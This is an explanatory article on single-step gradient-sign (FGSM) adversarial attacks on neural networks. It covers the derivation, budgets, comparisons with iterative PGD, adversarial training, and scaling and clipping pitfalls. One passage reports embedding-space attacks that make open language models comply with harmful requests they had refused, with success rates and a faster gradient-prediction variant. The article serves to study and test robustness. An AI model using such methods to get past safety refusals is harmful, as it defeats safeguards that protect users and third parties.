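# Single-step gradient-sign adversarial attacks on neural networks: how they work and where they fail

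## What a single-step gradient-sign attack is

A neural network that classifies images accurately will often give a wrong answer when an image is altered very slightly in a direction chosen to cause an error. The altered image is called an adversarial input (or, in many papers, an "adversarial example"), and a procedure for producing one is an adversarial attack. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is one of the simplest and fastest attacks. It calculates once, for all pixels, whether brightening or darkening each one would push the network towards error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) introduced and named the method. FGSM works with any type of input, provided the network's gradients can be computed, though most of the literature concerns images.

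### The classifier and the input gradient

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers x, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. It returns a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which papers usually report as the network's confidence. For MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits, the classifier takes 784 numbers and returns ten logits.

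The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose true label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the true class. Cross-entropy is about 0.1 when that confidence is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, guided by the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which contains one derivative per weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. For an image, this gradient has one entry per pixel, positive where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative where brightening it would lower the loss. Backpropagation (the backward pass) computes both gradients. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, gets the input gradient by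 adding one line to ordinary evaluation code so that the library tracks derivatives for the image as well.

### The budget and the three rates

An attack needs a limit on how much it may change an image, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image entirely. Gradient-sign attacks limit the maximum norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single input value. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to 0.1 in either direction. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the choice of norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not change its answer because of differences too small for the file format to record. Many later tests use budgets well above that level, and a value of ε can be interpreted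 only if the scale of the input is known.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. The success rate is the share of correctly classified clean inputs that the attack turns into errors.

Inkawhich's run provides enough information to work out all three. The network classified 9,912 of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly, and the code attacked only those. The tutorial prints the robust accuracy at each budget, and dividing the number of new errors by 9,912 gives the success rate.

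| ε (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Still correct, of 10,000 | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 9,912 | 99.1% | – |
| 0.05 | 9,605 | 96.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.10 | 8,743 | 87.4% | 11.8% |
| 0.15 | 7,108 | 71.1% | 28.3% |
| 0.20 | 4,859 | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 2,718 | 27.2% | 72.6% |
| 0.30 | 1,411 | 14.1% | 85.8% |

Robust accuracy and success rate add up to almost 100% here only because the clean accuracy was almost 100%. If a network has a clean accuracy of 70% and a robust accuracy of 35%, the attack's success rate is 50%, not the 65% you would get by subtracting the robust accuracy from 100%. Goodfellow and colleagues give the error rate on attacked inputs, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

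Of these figures, only clean accuracy describes the network alone. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) calls the robust accuracy that such attacks yield "protocol-specific". The same network gets a different robust accuracy when the attack or the budget changes.

### What the attacker knows and how many steps the attack takes

Computing the gradient for FGSM requires the network's weights. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls attacks that assume full knowledge of the system white-box, and those that assume little or none black-box. A black-box attacker may be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but NIST makes it to test systems against the worst case, and people testing their own network already have its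 weights. An attacker without the weights can run FGSM on a different network and hope that the altered input also fools the target, which is called a transfer attack.

Attacks also differ in how many times they compute the gradient. A single-step attack builds its adversarial input from one gradient computation. An iterative attack takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats, clipping any pixel change larger than ε back to ε after each step. Kurakin and colleagues turned FGSM into an iterative attack, and Madry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard version. Both kinds of attack work within the same ε, so the iterative attack's advantage comes from correcting its direction as it goes rather than from making a larger change.

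The difference between FGSM and PGD depends on the perturbation budget ε. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small MNIST network to a clean accuracy of 98.63% and attacked it with FGSM and 20-step PGD. At ε = 0.02 the attacks had nearly the same effect, leaving accuracies of 97.67% under FGSM and 97.58% under PGD. At ε = 0.15 FGSM left 60.20% and PGD 32.47%, so someone who ran only FGSM would have credited the network with almost twice the accuracy that PGD left it. At ε = 0.30 accuracy was close to zero under both attacks (1.72% and 0.41%).

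### The formula, and the panda

In symbols, FGSM is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where x′ is the adversarial input and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or, for an entry of exactly zero, 0. In words: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keep only the signs, multiply them by ε and add the result to the image. A pixel with a large derivative and a pixel with a tiny one both move by the full ε. Discarding the sizes looks wasteful, but if the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the most damaging change that the budget allows.

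The best-known example comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. They took a picture that GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient with one backward pass, multiplied its signs by ε = 0.007, and added the result to the picture. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the change was invisible to a human eye. On GoogLeNet's number scale for pixels, 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

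The formula contains only the true label, so the attack pushes the image away from that label without choosing "gibbon" or any other label as a target. GoogLeNet labelled the added pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the error comes from combining the pattern with this photograph. The network was far more confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one, so low confidence would not have revealed the attack.

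A single photograph doesn't show how common such inputs are, so Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates over whole test sets, using smaller networks and larger perturbations. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%, and that of a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, reached an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. A change of a quarter of the range from black to white is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are close to being either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

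### From constrained search to one backward pass

The term "adversarial examples" is slightly older than FGSM. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), when they found that image classifiers fail on inputs almost identical to ones they get right. According to NIST, Biggio and colleagues independently developed gradient-based attacks in the same year.

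Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for adversarial inputs as a constrained optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that the network classifies x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays in the valid range. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum, c·‖r‖ + J(θ, x + r, l), which penalises both the size of the change and the network's loss for label l. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that evaluates the gradient repeatedly, and also searched for the smallest weight c at which the attack still worked. This method found adversarial inputs reliably, but it took many passes through the network for every image.

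In FGSM, the attacker fixes the size of the change in advance, computes it with one backward pass, and checks whether the network's answer changes. The method does not look for the smallest change that works or aim at a particular wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues' motive was partly theoretical. They suspected that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and they took the success of such a crude linear method as evidence for this.

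FGSM's speed mattered most for adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial inputs so that it learns to resist them. This had been hard to explore with L-BFGS because it was so slow. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial inputs throughout training, and their maxout network's error rate on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured this improvement with the same attack they had used in training, a practice that later caused considerable problems.

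### Present uses

More than ten years on, FGSM is no longer a strong attack, but researchers still run it constantly, often as a quick first test. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) compares several loss functions for training and uses FGSM, with budgets up to 8/255, to check adversarial robustness. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, accuracy collapsed at 8/255 whichever loss had trained the network. This is enough to show that the networks are not robust at that budget, because a network that fails against one gradient step will not do better against a more careful attack. Accuracies on plain MNIST stayed high, but this is much weaker evidence, because 8/255 is only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an ordinary network trained by Hummel and colleagues still got 95% of its answers right at 0.05. *DeepFool* (2015) had already warned that imprecise attacks can lead to misleading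 conclusions about robustness.

Other studies run both FGSM and PGD. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses PGD as its main attack and FGSM to check that the vulnerability does not depend on one way of constructing the attack. At ε = 0.3, FGSM had success rates of 14.3% against logistic regression and 18.6% against a small neural network, and the curves for the two attacks nearly coincide. The close match is expected for logistic regression, since Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM is exact there, and PGD's extra steps cannot improve on it because the model is linear.

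PGD did more damage than FGSM on a larger system. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked YOLOv8, a network that finds and labels objects in a camera image, on a testbed with a small robot car. They used the gradient of the detector's training loss, which measures errors in each object's position and class. At ε = 0.04, FGSM lowered precision (the share of reported objects that were really there) from 0.73 to 0.38, and recall (the share of real objects that the detector found) from 0.68 to 0.46. PGD lowered them to about 0.22 and 0.15.

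The method is also used today in adversarial training, where speed matters more than strength. Adversarial training needs a new adversarial version of every training image on every pass through the data. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) explains that "fast" adversarial training uses a single step because multi-step attacks take too much computation. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty such fast methods under identical conditions and tested them with AutoAttack, a demanding ensemble of attacks. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training took about 2,000 seconds and reached a robust accuracy of 37.3%. PGD training took about 7,000 seconds and reached 44.3%, or 50.5% when it also averaged the network's weights during training. FGSM-PGI, a refined single-step method that starts each perturbation from gradient information saved earlier in training,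 reached 49.9% in about 2,650 seconds.

A well-designed single-step method can come within a point of PGD training in well under half the time, but single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes this as a collapse within a few epochs (passes through the training data), in which robustness to PGD drops to 0% while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly.

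## Computing the step, and when one step is not enough

The FGSM formula comes from treating the loss near the image as a linear function of the pixel values. This is nearly correct for small enough changes, and the worst change within the budget then takes only a few lines of algebra to find. With a larger budget, the loss can curve significantly within the allowed range. A single step can then produce an image with a much lower loss than the worst image allowed, or even a lower loss than the original.

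### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) at the unaltered image and η for the change that the attacker adds. The first-order approximation of the loss is

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

with one product for each of the n input values. The first term on the right is a constant, so the attacker wants the largest possible sum of products while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and +ε. These limits describe a box of half-width ε around the image. Since the limit on one pixel doesn't depend on the others, the attacker can maximise each product separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the product equals ε|gᵢ|. A pixel with gᵢ = 0 has no first-order effect on the loss, and the sign function leaves it alone.

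Together these choices give η = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM, and the predicted rise in the loss is

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove a general rule that contains this one. If the attacker's limit is on the ordinary Euclidean length of the change (its L2 norm), for instance, the best step points along the gradient itself, and the predicted rise is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

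The predicted rise in loss depends on the size of the gradient, but the step itself depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change those signs, so summing the loss over a batch of images gives the same attack as averaging it, as long as the images don't affect each other's predictions. The predicted rise also helps explain the effect of training on FGSM inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that, for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs amounts to adding a penalty on ‖g‖₁ to the ordinary loss.

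### The linear case, with numbers

Suppose that a classifier has two classes and computes one score, w·x + b, by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding the results. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Let the average absolute weight be 0.01 and the budget ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM moves every input in the direction that hurts the score, so all the contributions add up:

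0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

If random noise instead moves each input up or down by the same ε, with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weights have the same magnitude, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017. FGSM changes each input by the same amount as the noise but moves the score about 55 times as far.

In logistic regression the score is the logarithm of the odds, so these shifts translate directly into changes in confidence. If the classifier labels an image correctly with 70% confidence, FGSM lowers that confidence to 47%, and the classifier mislabels the image. Noise two standard deviations in the harmful direction lowers it from 70% to 69%.

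The loss on this image rises from 0.36 to 0.75, a gain of 0.40 before rounding, whereas ε‖g‖₁ predicts a gain of only 0.29. FGSM is still the best possible attack here. The loss rises whenever the score for the true class falls, so the change that lowers the score most also raises the loss most, whatever the shape of the curve relating them. This is what Goodfellow and colleagues mean when they call FGSM exact for logistic regression. Their classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

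"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives the shift in a weighted sum as εmn, for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. A change too small to notice in any one pixel therefore has a large total effect when thousands of pixels contribute. In a control experiment, training a maxout network on images with random ±ε noise left its error rate under FGSM at 86.2%, barely below the ordinary network's 89.4%. Random noise has an average effect of zero on any weighted sum, so the noisy training images almost never contained a perturbation like the one in the test.

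### Does the effect grow with the number of inputs?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that m does not stay fixed as the number of pixels grows. If it did, εmn would make an image with four times as many pixels four times as vulnerable. Before training, software sets a network's weights at random, making them smaller when a unit has more inputs so that its output stays in a sensible range. A typical weight then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the total shift grows with √n instead of n. In the example above, going from 3,072 to 12,288 inputs while holding the weights at 0.01 would raise the shift from 0.96 to 3.86. If the weights halve to 0.005, the shift rises only to 1.93.

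Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the square-root law for a wide class of networks with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), but only at initialisation. The proof does not cover residual networks, whose connections skip over layers. To test whether the law holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. Copying pixels adds no information and makes the task no harder, and accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. The average L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it, though it reduced accuracy somewhat.

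Larger photographs show the same tendency as the artificially enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, took detailed pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes and shrank them to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks across four architectures, with and without defences. At higher resolutions, an attack needed a smaller average squared change per pixel to succeed on 90% of images. They used an iterative attack that seeks a small Euclidean distance, so the experiment is evidence about input size in general and does not test the square-root law for FGSM.

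Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes of images occupy a rapidly shrinking share of the input space as resolution rises. This contradicts some theories that adversarial inputs are unavoidable in high-dimensional spaces, which assume that each class spreads widely over the space. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible for the vulnerability. In practice, the same ε can be a harsher test for a network with larger images than for an otherwise similar one.

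### The linear explanation and its critics

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that FGSM succeeds on deep networks because they behave too much like linear models. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and designers choose them because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Their evidence included the high error rates that FGSM produced on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also tracked a network's ten logits for an image of a 4 while increasing ε along the FGSM direction. The logits moved along visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

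A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a confident answer only near a stored pattern, so it does not extrapolate in straight lines. FGSM still produced an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST when used against an RBF network. The maxout network had been highly confident in its errors, but the RBF network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images.

These results show that an attack designed for linear models can break many deep networks. They are weaker evidence that the networks are close to linear, because FGSM can succeed by raising the loss enough to change the label, even if ε‖g‖₁ is a poor estimate of that rise. Even so, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted".

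Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are linear over the length of an FGSM step. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, and its output is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every boundary between regions along a line from one image to another, and they applied it to lines from a clean image to a misclassified FGSM version. If the network were linear over that distance, the line would stay inside one region, but it crossed many. It also tended to cross more than a line of the same length in a random direction. On one of their two image sets, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings for a normally trained network was 1.36, and the middle half of the images had ratios between 0.99 and 1.76.

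Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that crossing many boundaries would not matter if the gradient hardly changed at each one. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients in the regions along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

The 250% figure shows that the gradient at the clean image does not accurately describe the whole path. Its implications for FGSM are less clear, because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. A gradient that grew to three and a half times its original size without changing direction would also differ by 250%, and FGSM would then do more damage than predicted. The linear account seems to hold for budgets of about one step of an 8-bit image (1/255), at least on small networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an iterative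 method at 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than 1/255. The average size of the gradient at the clean images predicted the networks' vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of how each network was trained. Whether the linear account holds at 8/255 or 16/255 depends on the network, and it clearly fails on ImageNet classifiers.

### A larger budget that does not help

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with ε measured on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. Under FGSM, the classifier's error rate stayed between 63% and 69% from ε = 2 to ε = 32, so making ε sixteen times as large raised the error rate by at most a few percentage points.

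They also used one-step and iterative versions of an attack that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely. The iterative version changed each pixel by one level per step, taking five steps at ε = 4 and twenty at ε = 16. The table gives the robust accuracy of undefended networks. Its last row is for an iterative version of FGSM, which pushes the image away from the true label.

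| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, away from the true label | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

At ε = 2 the one-step attack is not far behind its iterative version, but at ε = 16 it leaves more than forty times as many images correctly classified. Robust accuracy under the one-step attack even rises from 27.2% to 29.5% when ε doubles from 8 to 16. The box of half-width 16 contains every image in the box of half-width 8, so the network cannot be safer at the larger ε. When robust accuracy rises with ε, the attack is missing adversarial inputs that exist.

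Taking more steps is not enough on its own. The iterative attack on the true label also stalls. At ε = 16 it leaves 25.9% of images correctly classified, while the iterative attack towards the least likely class leaves 0.7% with the same number of steps. Testing only the true-label attack would suggest that iteration barely matters on ImageNet.

### Why the full step overshoots

An image with only two pixels is enough to show the problem. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the loss rises by

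2a + b − 20ab

At the clean image, where a = b = 0, the gradient is (2, 1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by ε, and the predicted gain is 3ε. But the last term makes the pixels interact. Once the first pixel has risen by more than 0.05, the derivative for the second pixel is negative, and the attacker should lower the second pixel. FGSM still raises it because it takes both signs from the gradient at the clean image.

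The iterative attack in the next table takes steps of 0.02 and clips each pixel at ±ε. With ε = 0.1, it raises both pixels to 0.06 in three steps. When it recomputes the gradient there, the sign for the second pixel has changed, so it starts lowering that pixel. It ends with the first pixel at +0.1 and the second at −0.1, the worst point in the box.

| ε | Gain predicted by FGSM | Actual gain from FGSM | Gain from the iterative attack |
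|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.00 |

The columns show the same pattern as the ImageNet figures. The two attacks are equal at small budgets, but then doubling ε doesn't improve FGSM, while the iterative attack keeps improving. At ε = 0.2 FGSM lowers the loss, so the network would be more confident in the true label after the attack. The loss of a real ReLU network has no simple product term, but its slope changes whenever the path crosses into another linear region, and many small changes add up to a similar effect.

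An attacker can recover some of the lost gain by trying several lengths of the same step, which takes one forward pass per length and no further gradients. In the example, the best length is 0.075, which gives a gain of 0.11. That is better than −0.20 but far below the 1.00 that the iterative attack reaches, because the direction is also wrong. Another quick test is to compare the actual rise in the loss with ε‖g‖₁. If the actual rise is much smaller, or negative, the loss has curved enough within the budget to weaken the attack, and the success rate of FGSM is a poor guide to what an iterative attack would achieve.

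The gap between one step and many also appears in newer language models. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) attacked three open language models through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the model. They counted an attack as successful if the model complied with a harmful request it had previously refused. On Qwen3-4B, FGSM succeeded for 12.6% of requests and a ten-step attack for 35.6%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 24.5% and 72.1%.

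Adversarially trained networks can be closer to linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance in networks trained to resist PGD or to satisfy mathematical robustness guarantees. They could not tell whether having fewer regions causes the robustness or results from it.

### Which label to use

FGSM as defined so far uses the true label, but an attacker who doesn't have it can use the label that the network predicts for the clean image. The two labels are the same for every image that the network classifies correctly, so the attack is also the same and the success rate does not depend on the choice. The attacks differ only on images that the network already gets wrong. Pushing such an image away from its wrong label can accidentally move it to the right one, which raises robust accuracy. Counting every clean error as an error under attack,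 without attacking the image, removes the discrepancy.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend the predicted label for testing, on account of label leaking, which affects networks trained on single-step adversarial inputs.

The least-likely-class attack reverses the sign in the formula, because it lowers the loss for a chosen label instead of raising the loss for the true one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_LL))

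Here y_LL is the class with the smallest logit on the clean image. On ImageNet, the one-step version gave error rates between 69.2% and 72.8%, slightly above FGSM's 63–69%. Its errors also tend to be more serious, because ImageNet contains many similar classes, including many dog breeds, and an attack that only moves away from the true label succeeds if it changes the prediction from one breed to another. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a random target class.

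A robustness test can run both the true-label and least-likely-label versions, which takes two backward passes per image. An image should count as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after each attack.

### Sign or scaled gradient

Some one-step attacks keep the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes one that divides the gradient by its Euclidean length and another that divides it by its largest entry. Which of the two is stronger depends on how the test measures the budget.

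For three pixels with gradient (0.4, 0.1, −0.1), the sign attack moves each pixel by ε, for a predicted gain of 0.6ε. Dividing the gradient by its largest entry and multiplying by ε gives a step of (ε, 0.25ε, −0.25ε). This step stays within the same per-pixel limit but has a predicted gain of only 0.45ε, because the second and third pixels move a quarter as far as they could. If the limit is on Euclidean length instead, a step along the gradient is better than the sign step, with a predicted gain of 0.73ε at the same length. That step moves the first pixel by 1.63ε, which would exceed a maximum-norm limit of ε.

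When the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, the derivation favours the sign. Consistent with this, Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks benefited less from training on inputs made with a scaled gradient than from FGSM training, and they suggested that such inputs may be easier to classify. Ciosek and colleagues found lower success rates for the scaled gradient than for the sign on all three language models, for example 9.7% against 12.6% on Qwen3-4B. However, they set the two attacks' budgets in different norms, so the comparison also depends on how large they made each budget.

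### Predicting the gradient, or computing less of it

The backward pass takes up most of FGSM's running time on a large network. Ciosek and colleagues avoid it by predicting the gradient from a hidden state, the list of numbers an intermediate layer produces as the network processes an input. They computed exact gradients for a set of training prompts and fitted a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the hidden state at one layer. To attack a new prompt, they run the network only as far as that layer, apply the regression and take the signs of the result.

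On Qwen3-4B, this raised the number of attempts per second from 5.1 to 60.5. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but the number of successful attacks per second still rose from 0.65 to 4.11. Fitting the regression also takes time, and in one configuration an attacker would have to attack between about 1,300 and 2,100 inputs before the method saved any time overall. The regression works only for the model and type of prompt it was fitted to, and its quality varies. In a test with a second set of harmful requests, the success rate on Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 22.0% with exact gradients to 4.0% with predicted ones.

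Predicted gradients work poorly with iteration. On Qwen3-4B, taking ten steps instead of one nearly tripled the success rate with exact gradients, but with predicted gradients the rate fell from 6.8% of requests with one step to 3.9% with ten. Ciosek and colleagues think the regression's errors build up from step to step. The method therefore suits someone who needs many adversarial inputs, for instance for training. As a robustness test, it would make the model look safer than exact FGSM does, and FGSM already misses most of what a ten-step attack finds.

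Another way to reduce computation is to attack only the pixels that matter most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*. Backpropagation on an ordinary computer returns the derivatives for all pixels at once, but on their quantum processor the number of circuit runs grew with the number of derivatives they wanted. Their classifier told handwritten Qs from Ts in images of 15 by 15 pixels. They averaged the absolute gradients over 20 test images, selected the 15% of pixels with the largest averages, and from then on computed derivatives for those pixels alone and perturbed only them. This cut the number of circuit runs for each gradient by a factor of almost seven.

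The selected pixels held at least about 90% of the gradient's L1 norm. Since the predicted gain is ε times that norm, the attack lost at most about a tenth of its predicted effect while leaving 85% of the pixels unchanged. This result depends on the gradient being uneven across pixels. In the linear example with 3,072 equal weights, attacking 15% of the inputs would produce exactly 15% of the shift.

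Leaving out the small derivatives also helped because measurements on a quantum processor are noisy, and noise can determine the sign of a derivative that is close to zero. FGSM would still move that pixel by the full ε. Zhang and colleagues report that the restriction made their adversarial inputs more reproducible. On ten of the letter images, they also ran the restricted attack in small steps until the classifier failed. It failed at a distance only about 0.003 above the theoretical minimum, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how far apart two quantum states are.

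## Setting the perturbation size: input range, clipping and rounding

The perturbation that reaches the network can differ from the reported ε. The tester may have applied ε on the wrong input scale, and clipping and rounding to valid pixel values can shrink or enlarge even a correct step.

### Converting ε between scales

Most image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a difference of one on this scale is called one level. Software rescales these values before passing them to the network. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) lists input ranges of 0 to 1, −1 to 1 and −3 to 3. Many networks take standardised inputs, computed by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. The subtraction shifts the clean and attacked images equally, so only the division affects ε.

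*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) describes a budget of 8 pixel levels as common. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is 8/255, or about 0.031. If the software then divides the pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, the same budget becomes about 0.125.

| Input scale | One level | Eight levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.063 |
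| Standardised, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.125 |

If a tester adds 0.031 directly to the standardised input, each pixel moves by only 0.031 × 0.25, which is two levels instead of eight, and the network looks more robust than it is. The opposite mistake, adding 0.125 to an input between 0 and 1, moves each pixel by 32 levels. In Inkawhich's run on MNIST, reducing ε by a factor of four, from 0.20 to 0.05, lowered FGSM's success rate from 51.0% to 3.1%.

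Some networks standardise each colour channel with its own standard deviation, so the same step in standardised units changes the channels by different amounts in pixel levels. With standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.30, a step of 0.125 changes one channel by 6.4 levels and the other by 9.6. The simplest remedy is to treat standardisation as the first layer of the network and attack the image before that layer, so that ε is measured in pixel values. The direction of the attack stays the same, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any derivative.

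Published values of ε can also be ambiguous, because they depend on the input scale. The panda's ε of 0.007 would be 1.8 levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but it stood for about one level on GoogLeNet's scale, which is consistent with inputs from −1 to 1. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits six attacks to a maximum perturbation of 0.3 without stating the scale. The scale cannot be 0 to 255, because rounding to whole levels would then have restored every original image, and the attacks still fooled the networks on at least 84% of images after rounding. The limit would be about 77 levels if the scale is 0 to 1, or about 19 if the inputs were standardised with a standard deviation of 0.25.

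### Small ranges and clipping

The same ε has a larger effect when the valid input range is smaller. An ε of 8 is about 3% of a range from 0 to 255, but 12.5% of a range from 0 to 64. If a sensor records the same scenes in the smaller range, a network needs weights about four times as large to separate them, so the same ε shifts its scores about four times as far.

In the smaller range, a larger share of values also lies close to a limit, where an attack has less room to change them. If values are spread evenly over a range of width R, the share within ε of either limit is 2ε/R, which is 6% for the larger range in the example and 25% for the smaller one.

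The attacked image must stay within the valid range, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. Software enforces this by clipping. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give a formula for clipping an attacked value X′ both to the valid range and to the budget around the original value X:

min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

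For a pixel at 250 and ε = 8, a step towards white gives 258, which clipping reduces to 255, so the pixel moves by 5 levels instead of 8. A pixel already at 255 doesn't move if the gradient sign is positive, but moves by the full 8 if it is negative.

Clipping therefore lowers the predicted rise in the loss below ε‖g‖₁. The corrected prediction is the sum over i of |gᵢ| times the distance that value i actually moved. For a linear loss, clipped FGSM is still the best attack available, because each pixel's limits don't depend on the other pixels.

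If all derivatives have the same magnitude and random signs, and 80% of an image's values are at a limit of the input range, clipping removes 40% of the attack's predicted gain, because half of the values at a limit would move out of range. If the values are instead spread evenly over the range, clipping removes an average of ε/(2R) of the gain, where ε is the perturbation size and R is the width of the range. This is 1.6% for a perturbation of 8 levels out of 255.

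MNIST digits resemble the first case because their pixels are nearly black or white. Natural photographs are closer to the second, apart from deep shadows and overexposed skies. The 40% figure is only a rough guide for MNIST because a trained network's derivatives vary in size from pixel to pixel. Pixels in the corners are black in almost every digit, and their derivatives may be so small that losing them weakens the attack only slightly.

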